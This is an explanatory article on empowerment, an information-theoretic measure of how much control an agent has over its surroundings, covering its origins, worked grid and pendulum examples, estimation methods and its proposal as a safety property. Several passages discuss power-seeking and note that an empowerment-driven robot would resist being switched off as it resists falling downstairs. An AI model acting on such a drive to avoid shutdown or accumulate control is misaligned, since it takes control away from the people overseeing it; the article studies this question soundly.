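# Agents that keep or seek control over their environment: measurement, safety case and risks

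## What it means for an agent to control its surroundings

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a household robot or a program that reads files and runs commands on a computer. An agent controls its environment to the extent that it can bring about distinguishable outcomes by choosing different actions. In 2005, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure of this ability called empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions could carry into its later sensor readings.

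The measure can also serve as a motive, since an agent with no other task can act to keep its own empowerment high. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a motive would make a capable system safer or more dangerous.

### The loop between agent and environment

A small wheeled robot on a large floor divided into square cells can serve as an example. The robot is a physical version of the simulated agent that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed on an endless grid in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of the two papers that introduced the measure. At each time step, the robot moves one cell left, right, forward or back, or stays where it is. A sensor detects which cell it is on. There is also a box on the floor, which the robot may or may not be able to push and its sensor may or may not detect.

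The state of the environment is everything that affects what happens next, including the position of the box and the condition of the robot's own body. A jammed wheel, for example, is part of the state because it changes what a given move will do.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the loop that joins these parts. The robot picks an action based on its sensor reading. The action and the current state, perhaps with some chance mixed in, determine the next state, which produces the next reading. This is the simplest version, for a robot without memory; a robot with memory would also use earlier readings. The circular arrangement is much older than the empowerment work. Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, used it to distinguish cybernetic systems from all others. In his account, effectors,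 such as muscles or motors, connect to a sense organ, which acts back on the effectors.

On the Hertfordshire definition, an agent's influence counts as control only if its effects get back to the agent's own sensors. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain why in *Empowerment*, their companion paper of the same year, using the example of turning a page. Turning it with the left hand is the same action as turning it with the right if only the page that ends up open matters, but a different action if the feeling of the hand moving matters too. To settle which differences matter, they count those the agent's sensors can detect. They accept that this has odd consequences, such as that a neurosurgeon might notice you can make a particular neuron fire, but you have no control over it in their sense if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly.

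This makes the measure computable from the agent's own point of view, as intended, but it also means the measure can miss harm to others. If the robot backs into a vase that its sensor cannot detect, and the wreckage never affects any later reading, the damage adds nothing to the robot's measured control.

### Three uses of the word "control"

Julian Rotter, an American psychologist, introduced the term *locus of control* in the 1950s and 1960s for a person's belief, which may be wrong, about whether outcomes depend on their own actions. A student who blames a failed exam on studying too little has an internal locus of control, and one who blames the examiner has an external one.

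An agent can be badly wrong about how much control it has. In experiments that Martin Seligman and his colleagues ran in the late 1960s, dogs first received electric shocks that they could not stop. Many of them later sat through shocks that they could have escaped by jumping a low barrier, as if they still had no control. Seligman called this learned helplessness. Salge and colleagues count this work among the roots of empowerment, interpreting it to mean that people learn to avoid states in which their actions have random effects or none. That goes somewhat beyond the dog experiments, in which the animals gave up rather than avoiding such states. Some later research they cite is more relevant. People doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better where it was high. From here on, *locus of control* means where actual control over outcomes lies, whether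 with a person or a machine, regardless of what either believes.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is *controllable* if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs can take it from one to the other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman gave the definition around 1960. On an open floor, the robot's position is controllable, because it can move from any cell to any other. If the floor also holds a box that the robot cannot push, the robot and box together are not controllable, because no input moves the box. In a room with walls, a robot that can push but not pull may push a box into a corner. No sequence of moves will then get the box out, so this system is not controllable either.

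Kalman's definition is close to empowerment, but it gives a yes or no for the whole system, and control theorists treat sensing separately, as observability. Empowerment is a matter of degree and depends on where the robot is now and how many time steps ahead one looks (the *horizon*). It falls when the robot's moves are unreliable or when the robot cannot perceive their effects.

AI-safety researchers often use "control" in another sense, to mean people's ability to stop, correct or redirect an AI system. The robot's off switch is the simplest example. A robot with no wheels and a working switch has almost no control over its surroundings, while its owner has plenty of control over it. If the robot could go anywhere and had disabled its switch, the reverse would be true. Below, *controllability by people* refers to the human ability, and "control" on its own refers to the agent's control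 over its surroundings.

### Influence in bits

A measure of an agent's control should track the distinguishable results it can bring about, rather than the number of actions available to it. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has no control despite having a hundred different actions, because they all lead, as far as it can perceive, to the same result. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from, however few actions it has. The measure should also handle results that depend partly on chance. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s for telephone and telegraph lines, provides tools for such a measure.

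Suppose the robot has only two actions, left and right, and reads its sensor one step later.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an observer is about something before seeing it. If the robot picks left or right with equal probability, the entropy of its action is one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. If it always goes left, the entropy is zero. If it goes left nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because an observer who guesses "left" will usually be right.

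*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. To find it, take the entropy of the robot's action and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the sensor reading is in. Say the robot picks with even odds again:

- If the wheels grip, the new position reveals the action completely. Nothing remains uncertain, and the mutual information is one bit.
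- If the wheels spin on ice and the robot stays put either way, the reading reveals nothing, and the mutual information is zero.
- If one move in ten goes the wrong way, the reading is good evidence but fallible. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

As a measure of control, mutual information has the drawback of depending on the robot's habits. If the robot that goes left nine times in ten has good wheels, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits, even though it could go right more often. *Channel capacity* does not depend on these habits. In Shannon's theory, a channel is anything that takes in a signal and delivers a possibly garbled signal, and its capacity is the greatest mutual information between the two over all ways of choosing the input. Here the input is the robot's actions and the output is its later sensor readings. With good wheels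 the capacity is one bit, whatever the robot usually does. With all five moves on an open floor it is about 2.3 bits, because the robot can reach five cells and tell them apart.

Empowerment is this capacity, measured over a chosen horizon. It therefore describes what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the "empty shell" of its body. A robot that has sat still all morning has as much empowerment as one that has been driving around, if both are now in the same state.

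Capacity also excludes correlations that the agent's actions did not cause. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish causation from correlation. For example, a robot might always roll left just before noon in a building where a bell rings at noon. The move predicts what the robot's microphone will pick up but does not influence it. To screen out such cases, Klyubin and colleagues draw the actions from a source of randomness independent of everything else in the system. Any trace of that randomness in a later sensor reading must then have come through the actions. If the robot rolled left at random times, the move would no longer predict the bell.

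### Where the idea came from

The idea that keeping choices open is good had been around in psychology and cybernetics for some time. The German psychologist Rainer Oesterreich, who wrote about control and the regulation of action in *Handlungsregulation und Kontrolle* (1981), held that agents should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes. Salge and colleagues give his term for this as *Effizienzdivergenz*, or "efficiency divergence". His idea is close to the two-action example above, but it does not measure control in bits.

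Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who helped found cybernetics, proposed a similar idea as an ethical principle: act always so as to increase the number of choices. He did not intend it as a formula for self-interest. In his 1991 lecture, he contrasted the detached observer, who tells others what they shall do, with a participant in human relations, who can only tell himself what he shall do. He left open whose choices should increase, but when people depend on one another, it is natural to include other people's. Pangaro recalls in *Invitation to Recursioning Heinz von Foerster* that von Foerster disliked the word "options", which the later literature adopted, because it suggests many arbitrary variants.

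In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv turned the idea into a number based on the agent's own choices. They started from the problem that designers of adaptive systems normally have to write and adjust a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for every machine and task. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and sugar level. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that although the mechanism is universal, the choice of variables is not, and evolution has to settle it separately for different groups of organisms.

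Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity underlying the many variables that affect how well different agents do, such as sugar concentration for a bacterium, status in the group for a chimpanzee, and money for a person. They argue that all of these give the agent more options: more sugar lets the bacterium live longer and so reach more places, higher status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things. They summarize the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They also cite the board game Othello, where players improved once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

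There was also an evolutionary argument for empowerment. Death is a poor source of feedback on behaviour, since a single wrong action can kill and populations are small compared with the number of possible behaviours. An animal would therefore benefit from an internal signal of whether its current situation is good. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the first years of research, compares this to owning a corkscrew. Most people would say they would rather have one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they do not reach that answer by simulating the rest of their lives. The review treats empowerment as a stand-in for this kind of preparedness.

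The examples are suggestive, since each is easy to see as a case of having options, but they are not yet evidence that animals follow such a drive. Salge and colleagues say that the work so far is not a conclusive argument for their hypotheses about evolution and behaviour. They make only the weaker claim that organisms act *as if* they were maximising empowerment. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer reached a similar principle from thermodynamics in 2013, but Salge and colleagues note that the physical law needed to ground it has not yet been derived from first principles. The biology matters less for artificial agents, because an engineer can build the drive in and see what the machine does.

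### A drive without a goal

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes empowerment as an intrinsic motivation that does not specify how to act to achieve particular goals. It differs from curiosity, which also requires no outside reward. A curious robot leaves a room once it has learned everything about it, whereas an empowerment-driven robot will stay in a familiar room that has plenty of exits.

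People who propose the drive as a safeguard value that openness because an agent that still has control over its surroundings has a way out of trouble its designers did not foresee. Other researchers see the same tendency as a hazard, and some expect it to appear even if nobody builds it in. Alexander Turner and his colleagues argue in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) that for many different goals, the best course of action involves keeping options open.

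The founding papers contain material for both the safety case and the risks. Klyubin and colleagues include animals striving for domination and states striving for power among their examples of the drive. A chimpanzee can only rise in rank if another falls, so some of the control an agent gains this way is taken from others. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and remark that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. In a robot alone on a cluttered floor, that aversion would keep it away from stairwells and flat batteries. But a person about to switch the robot off would also bring its empowerment to zero, and the robot could not tell her from the stairwell by that number alone. When does an agent's drive to keep control protect the people around it, and when does it take control away from them?

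## How an agent's control is measured

For an agent in state *s* that looks *n* steps ahead, the formula for empowerment is

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

Here *a* is a sequence of *n* actions, such as "left, then left again", and *p*(*a*) is a rule that gives each sequence a probability. *A* is the sequence the agent draws using this rule, and *S′* is what its sensors register after the last action. *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*) is the mutual information between *A* and *S′* when the agent starts in *s*. The maximum over all such rules is a channel capacity. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Some papers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

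Because mutual information is symmetric, one can also compute it as *H*(*S′* | *s*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*, *s*), the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known. An agent scores well only if outcomes vary a lot and its own choices account for the variation. A slot machine with two identical levers produces varied outcomes, but the choice of lever does not affect them, so the two entropies are equal and choosing between the levers gives the gambler no empowerment.

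The formula for empowerment contains no goal, whereas POWER, a measure from Turner and colleagues, averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals.

### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so the entropy of the outcome given the actions is zero. The entropy of the outcome alone is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and for *N* outcomes it is then log₂ *N*. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

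The wheeled robot from the earlier example has five actions, one of which is staying put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Where the robot stands | Cells within one step | Bits | Cells within two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 | 1.58 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Dead end of the corridor | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 |

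The robot always has the same five actions. In the dead end, three of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put.

On the open floor there are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 results, because different sequences can lead to the same cell. Five of them end where the robot started. If the robot chose among all 25 with equal odds, it would end up at the start more often than in any other cell, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. The capacity is higher, at 3.70 bits, because it is the maximum over all ways of setting the odds, including those that make redundant sequences less likely.

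In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues did this calculation for every cell of a walled 10-by-10 maze, looking five steps ahead. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. On an endless open floor, 61 cells would be reachable, or 5.93 bits. Cells with high values also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only five steps. This pattern cannot hold in every environment, because the surroundings may be different more than five steps away.

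### Actions that sometimes fail

Counting outcomes no longer works when actions misfire. Suppose the robot's only actions are "left" and "right", and each goes the wrong way one time in ten. Both outcomes are still possible, so counting them would give 1 bit. But if the robot again chooses each action with equal probability, the mutual information is only 0.53 bits. Because both actions misfire equally often, no other probabilities give a higher value, so 0.53 bits is also the capacity.

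Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe empowerment in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can bring about. For the misfiring robot, this number is 2 to the power 0.53, or about 1.4. Their example is a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that can move in four directions and pick up or drop off a passenger. One move in five goes in a random direction. The taxi has 216 possible three-action sequences, but the effective number of outcomes is between about 5 and 16 in the states they plot.

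The taxi's score rises near a waiting passenger, because it can do something there that it cannot do elsewhere. The score rises more near the destination of a passenger on board. Part of that increase arises because the simulation ends the episode after a delivery and returns the taxi to the centre of the grid, which counts as one more thing the taxi can bring about.

When some actions are more reliable than others, choosing them with equal odds no longer maximizes the mutual information. Suppose the robot can either stay put, which always works, or drive forward, which works half the time because the wheels slip. The sensor registers whether it has moved. With equal odds on the two actions, the robot moves a quarter of the time. The entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits, and 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain once the action is known, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.311 bits. If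 the robot drives only 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.722 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

The 40% can be found with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action some starting probability. Equal odds will do.
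2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall under these probabilities.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes depart from the overall pattern. For each outcome, take log₂ of its probability under that action divided by its overall probability, then average over the outcomes the action produces.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and go back to step 2.

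In the first round, the slipping robot has a 25% overall chance of moving and a 75% chance of staying in place. "Stay" scores log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. "Drive" scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75), or 0.208 bits. The average of the two scores, weighted by how often the robot uses each action, is the mutual information, 0.311 bits. "Stay" is the more informative action in this round, so the update lowers the probability of driving from 50% to 46.4%. The next round gives 0.317 bits and lowers the probability to 44.1%. The process settles at 40%, where both actions score 0.322 bits and changing the probability in either direction would not increase the mutual information.

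The algorithm never raises an action's probability from zero, so every action must start with a positive probability. It also requires a model of the world that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. Someone has to supply that model, or the agent has to learn it.

### From a score to a choice of action

An agent that acts to keep its empowerment high uses empowerment to score states. For each available action, it averages the empowerment of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. A robot in the dead end compares 1 bit for staying with 1.58 bits for the neighboring cell, and moves there. The agent does not draw its actions from the distribution that attains the capacity. Doing so would make a robot on an open floor wander at random.

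*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also says that, when the measure is applied to people, the maximising behaviour is a way to score a state and does not predict what the person will do.

Two different quantities are called empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *The Geometry of Empowerment* with the example of a hiker on a mountain. *Potential* empowerment, the original measure, is how much the hiker could influence where she ends up. It is highest at the peak, where trails lead off on every side, so a hiker who maximises it climbs up and stays there. *Effective* empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves. A hiker who maximises it learns to walk down a different trail for each instruction she receives. Potential empowerment is the maximum effective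 empowerment obtainable from a given starting point.

Choosing the best next step also differs from planning. Suppose the robot in the dead end scores each cell by looking two steps ahead. The dead end scores 1.58 bits, the next cell 2 bits, and every cell in the middle of the corridor 2.32 bits. The robot advances two cells and then has no reason to go on, even if the corridor eventually opens into a hall. Ji and colleagues define their policy for potential empowerment as maximising the sum of future scores, with later ones counting for less. A robot following this policy could cross the flat stretch if it gave enough weight to future scores.

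The one-step method does better with some moving machines. A standard test is a pendulum that hangs from a motor too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up energy before it can balance upright, where a small push has a large effect on where it goes next. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) simulated this pendulum with a controller that got no reward for balancing and looked only half a second ahead. The controller ran the motor at full strength for about 13 seconds, brought the pendulum upright and kept it there with very small corrections.

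On the way up, such a pendulum passes through states that score lower than the ones it has just left. Salge and colleagues explain that a moving pendulum cannot hold its position, so at times every state it can reach next is worse than the present one. It therefore keeps moving through low-scoring states, whereas a robot on a floor would stop before entering them. The researchers call it an open question which systems allow local choices to lead to the best state overall.

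### What the answer depends on

With a one-step horizon, only obstacles next to the robot affect the score. The middle of a 3-by-3 room therefore scores 2.32 bits, the same as a point on an endless floor. A longer horizon gives the two different scores, but a very long one can erase the differences again. In a 10-by-10 maze without sealed-off parts, a robot that looks 100 steps ahead may be able to reach every cell from every other. Each cell then scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no state better than any other.

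Sensors can have the same effect. If the robot's sensors also recorded every action it had taken, including failed attempts to move into a wall, each sequence would have its own reading. The score would then be log₂ 5 bits per step of the horizon, wherever the robot stood. Measuring the whole path instead of the end point has a milder effect of the same kind. On the open floor, the 25 two-step sequences trace 25 different paths, so the score rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits without any change in what the robot can do.

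The box shows how much depends on what the sensors leave out. Say it is in the cell next to the robot, with open floor all around, and the robot looks two steps ahead:

- If the box is immovable, it blocks two of the 13 cells, and the robot scores 3.46 bits whether it can perceive the box or not.
- If the robot can push the box but its sensor does not register it, the robot still reaches 13 distinguishable results and scores 3.70 bits.
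- If the robot can push the box and also perceive it, three of the 13 cells split into two outcomes each, depending on whether the box has moved. That makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits.

The robot affects the box equally in the last two cases, so the extra 0.3 bits come entirely from the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern with a horizon of five steps. A visible, movable box raised the scores around it, an immovable one lowered them, and a movable box that the agent could not perceive left the scores the same everywhere. A designer who chooses the sensors therefore also chooses what the agent will be drawn to. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count.

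An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its present state. Suppose a robot's steering is reversed on half of all days. On a day when it knows which way the steering works, its choice between left and right is worth one bit. If it doesn't know, each action is equally likely to take it either way, so its empowerment, calculated from what it knows, is zero. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment is lowest for an agent that knows nothing about the state of the world, highest for one that knows it exactly, and in between (or equal to one of these) for one with partial knowledge.

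Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance (*open-loop* control). A *closed-loop* agent can react to what happens along the way. Suppose a turntable spins the robot to face north or south at random, and the robot then drives one cell forward or backward. Only its final position counts. If it has to choose "forward" or "backward" before the spin, either choice takes it north half the time and south half the time, so its empowerment is zero. If it can check a compass before driving, it can reach whichever cell it chooses, and its empowerment is one bit.

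In a deterministic world with a known starting state, feedback makes no difference to the final reading, because the agent can foresee everything it would have reacted to. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that feedback would matter little in most other cases too. Recent work increasingly allows for reactions. *Goal Revelation* uses *directed information*, a version of mutual information for channels with feedback, in which an action may depend on past observations but not on future ones. Ji and colleagues replace fixed sequences with *skills*, each a rule for how to react in any state. They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so that nearer outcomes count for more.

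### Estimating empowerment in large systems

The exact calculation soon becomes too large. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions, and that the calculation must be repeated for every state. In 2011, Tom Anthony and colleagues proposed keeping only the few short sequences that contribute most to the score, extending those from their end points, and pruning again. This makes longer horizons feasible but may discard a sequence that looks redundant early on and would have led somewhere new.

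Continuous quantities, such as a joint angle, pose a different problem. If a robot's actions and sensors had unlimited precision and there were no noise, it could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single movement, so its empowerment would be infinite. Real machines always have some noise, but in a noiseless simulation the researcher has to add it. The amount of noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

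*C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe learning for mobile robots, tries to remove this choice for deterministic systems. If the noise has constant size, the uncertainty left once the action is known is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which state scores highest. The paper drops that term and scores states only by the greatest spread of outcomes. The derivation ignores what the noise adds to the spread, which is reasonable only when the noise is small.

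Rounding is the crudest way to deal with continuous values. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line that can shift its position by 0.2. Rounding positions to whole numbers makes the agent appear to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can end up on either side of a boundary that exists only in the calculation. If the rounding is very fine, every action appears to have its own outcome, and every state gets the maximum score.

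Jung and colleagues avoid such boundaries by randomly sampling the possible outcomes of each action sequence and feeding estimates from the samples into the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Their method also learns the dynamics from the agent's experience. It can handle curved and irregular relationships between actions and outcomes, although in practice they assumed bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The main drawback is computing time. According to Salge and colleagues, all the applications in Jung and colleagues' paper had to run offline, so the method can't control a robot in real time.

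#### The linear-Gaussian channel

A much faster method assumes that small changes in the actions produce proportional changes in the outcome. The channel is then *S* = *TA* + *Z*, where *S* is the final state, *A* is the list of action values over the horizon, *Z* is Gaussian noise, and *T* is a matrix that gives how sensitive each part of the final state is to each action. The method also needs a limit on the total *power* of the actions, roughly their average squared size, because otherwise the agent could make any noise negligible by acting more forcefully.

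A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits *T* into separate channels that do not interfere with one another. Each has a gain σ, the factor by which it amplifies a push. If the noise has variance 1, the capacity is

*C* = max over *P*ᵢ of Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² *P*ᵢ)

where the *P*ᵢ are the amounts of power given to each channel and add up to the total, *P*. The gain is squared because power depends on the square of a push's size. Both Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues print the formula with an unsquared gain, so anyone who copies it from there while using the singular values of *T* will get the wrong numbers.

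*Water-filling* finds the best allocation of power across the channels. It treats power as water poured into a tank whose floor has height 1/σ² under each channel, so the lowest part fills first. With gains σ of 2 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A total power of 0.5 all goes to the stronger channel and yields 0.79 bits. With a total power of 3, the water level rises to 2.125, the weaker channel gets 1.125, and the capacity is 2.09 bits.

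The power limit can change which state scores higher. A state in which both gains are 1.5 scores lower than the state above at a power of 0.5 (0.64 bits against 0.79), but slightly higher at a power of 3 (2.13 bits against 2.09). Salge and colleagues found such reversals in the pendulum. With a strong enough motor, states near hanging straight down also scored high, and the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up. Making an agent stronger may therefore change which states it prefers, even if nothing else in its world changes.

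This method is closely related to Kalman's test for controllability. Consider a system whose next state is *Mx* + *Bu*, where *x* is the present state, *u* is the input, and *M* and *B* are fixed matrices. The system is controllable if the matrices *B*, *MB*, *M²B* and so on, placed side by side, cover every direction in which the state can vary. For such a system, the same matrices make up *T*. Kalman's test only checks whether each direction has a gain above zero, whereas empowerment also depends on how large the gains are.

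A cart on a frictionless track can be fully controllable in Kalman's sense while its empowerment comes entirely from one direction. Each push changes the cart's speed, which then changes its position. In units where these effects equal one, two pushes can produce any combination of position and speed, so the cart passes Kalman's test. But the two channels from pushes to final state have gains of about 1.62 and 0.62. When total power is below about 2.24, water-filling assigns all of it to the stronger channel, so the weaker one adds nothing to the cart's empowerment.

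Tiomkin and colleagues apply this approach to non-linear systems by following the path the system would take if the agent did nothing and measuring how small actions would change that path. They say the central matrix calculation is straightforward for up to a few hundred dimensions. They also show that a version of empowerment reduces to Lyapunov exponents (which describe how quickly small disturbances grow) restricted to the directions the agent can influence.

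The approximation assumes weak actions and Gaussian noise, and works only where the system's response is close to linear. It handles abrupt changes badly. A robot one cell away from the box gains a new ability when it touches the box, and Salge and colleagues warn that a smooth local approximation blurs this kind of discovery. The approximation also limits average power for mathematical convenience, whereas a real motor usually has a hard maximum. At the time of their review, they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity of a general multi-channel system under a hard maximum.

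#### Bounds from neural networks

When nobody has a model of the dynamics, a program can learn to estimate an agent's control from examples. In an influential method that Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced in 2015, a neural network infers the agent's actions from the starting state and the later observation. If it can do this reliably, the actions must have clearly affected that observation. The estimate is the average of log *q*(*a* | *s′*, *s*) − log *p*(*a*), where *q* is the probability the network assigns to the actions the agent took, and *p* is the probability with which the agent chose them.

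With exact averages, this estimate can never exceed the true mutual information, and it falls short by an amount that depends on how far *q* is from the correct probabilities. It is therefore called a *variational lower bound*. For the robot with good wheels that picks left or right with equal odds, the true value is one bit. If the network gives the correct action a probability of 0.8, the estimate is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits.

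A shortfall in the estimate matters only if it varies between states, because the agent chooses by comparing them. A network usually does worse where it has seen few examples, so the agent may avoid an unfamiliar state simply because the network underestimates the agent's control there. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that estimators of this type need a lot of data, are often unstable in training and may be biased. In the paper's tests, methods based on such bounds reproduced the correct pattern of scores in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. The paper promotes a rival method, so its comparison is not fully neutral, but the bias follows from the mathematics.

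#### A learned channel

Their own method goes back to Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*. It learns a new description of the world in which the linear-Gaussian formula works. One network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, and another compresses each sequence of actions. A third uses the compressed starting image to produce a matrix, which serves as *T*. Multiplying this matrix by the compressed actions should give the compressed later image. Training penalises errors in this prediction and any loss of detail when the networks turn the compressed versions back into images and actions. Water-filling then gives the capacity.

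The 2019 paper tested this on a pendulum that the program observed only through pairs of small images, the minimum needed to judge its speed. The resulting map of scores was "qualitatively similar" to one calculated from the known equations, and a program trained on those scores learned to balance the pendulum. That supports the ranking of states better than it supports the bits themselves. (The authors also applied the scores to a robot choosing between two tunnels, as a safety test.)

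The estimated capacity depends on the scale of the compressed description. If a network doubled every value in its description of the outcomes while the noise stayed the same, the estimate would go up, so the method includes a penalty to keep the scale steady. The method also assumes noise of the same size everywhere instead of estimating it. If the robot's moves had the same average effect on two patches of floor but scattered much more on one, the method would tend to give both patches the same score, although the robot has less control where its moves scatter more. Zhao, Lu and colleagues call their later version an unbiased estimator, but that can be true only to the extent that the learned channel is linear and Gaussian with the assumed noise.

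#### Estimators from 2026

In most of these methods, the actions used to calculate empowerment are separate from the actions the agent takes. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its method calculates empowerment from small variations around a planned sequence of actions, rather than around doing nothing as in the usual linear method, and adjusts the plan to raise the score. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. The full definition of empowerment already allows any mix of action sequences, so this recovers some of what is lost by considering only variations around inaction. The score now depends on the plan as well as the state.

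The method was tested on three simulated pendulum systems that started hanging down, using four planning algorithms. The agent received the task reward only when the pendulum was within 0.1 radians of upright. With this reward alone, every algorithm failed because none ever found the reward. With empowerment alone, the single pendulum was upright 23% to 59% of the time after the swing-up phase, depending on the algorithm, and the double pendulum 0% to 3%. With both together, the single pendulum reached 78% to 100%. The double pendulum reached 86% with one algorithm and 46% with another, but stayed at 0% with the other two. These tasks suit empowerment well because upright is both the goal and a state with high empowerment.

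In another test, a simulated one-legged hopping robot fell over and then recovered into a stable crouch, although it got no reward for getting up. The researchers were surprised that the crouch scored higher than standing straight. The results were also very sensitive to the horizon, which is how far ahead the method looks. A longer horizon did not always help, and the researchers knew of no general way to choose one. The method needs many simulated trials at each step and still relies on the linear-Gaussian assumption.

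Another large group of methods trains agents to acquire many distinguishable skills. These methods work with images and complicated bodies, and papers about them often mention empowerment. Ji and colleagues point out that these methods maximise effective empowerment, usually from one fixed starting state. The result is at most a lower bound on what the agent could do from there, and it does not by itself lead the agent to states with more options. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous systems, and their own experiments use small grids. Agents built on language models, whose actions and observations are text, need yet another kind of estimator.

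They also prove that in small worlds with a finite number of states, a state's potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task revealed later, provided that the possible rewards are spread evenly, with no outcomes favoured over others. With continuous states the guarantee fails. An agent can then have unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to improve its reward, because empowerment is measured in bits, which reflect the differences between outcomes but not how much those differences matter.

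## Why keeping control has been proposed as a safety property

Zhao and colleagues (2019) argue that a state is safe for an agent when the agent's actions can lead to many different later states, because it can then act to prevent the undesirable ones. They conclude that the higher an agent's empowerment, the safer it is. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who doesn't know where a penalty kick will go, so he stands in the middle of the goal, from which he can quickly reach either side.

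### The argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a state of high empowerment, an agent can reliably bring about many distinguishable futures.
2. If something goes wrong, at least one of those futures probably avoids the harm, and the agent can steer towards it.
3. An agent that has broken down or fallen into a trap has little or no empowerment.
4. A falling value therefore warns that such a state is near, and an agent that acts to keep the value high will turn back.

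The clearest case of lost control is a *terminal* state, which an agent can never leave and where no action makes any difference (*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, 2025). An agent that seeks control therefore avoids dying, as Salge and colleagues saw in a simulated world of blocks where nothing penalised death. Smaller losses of control can matter too. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a model in which an agent's actions become less predictable as its energy runs down. Its empowerment then drops before the battery is flat, which gives it a reason to recharge. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani call empowerment an "early warning metric" for an agent approaching the limits of what it can survive.

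Keeping control is attractive as a safety property because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that engineers could give a robot a usable rule against "harm", since even lawyers argue over what the word covers. They also note that the usual fallback, shutting the robot down, can cause harm if the robot is doing something vital. Empowerment requires only a model of how the robot's actions affect its later sensor readings.

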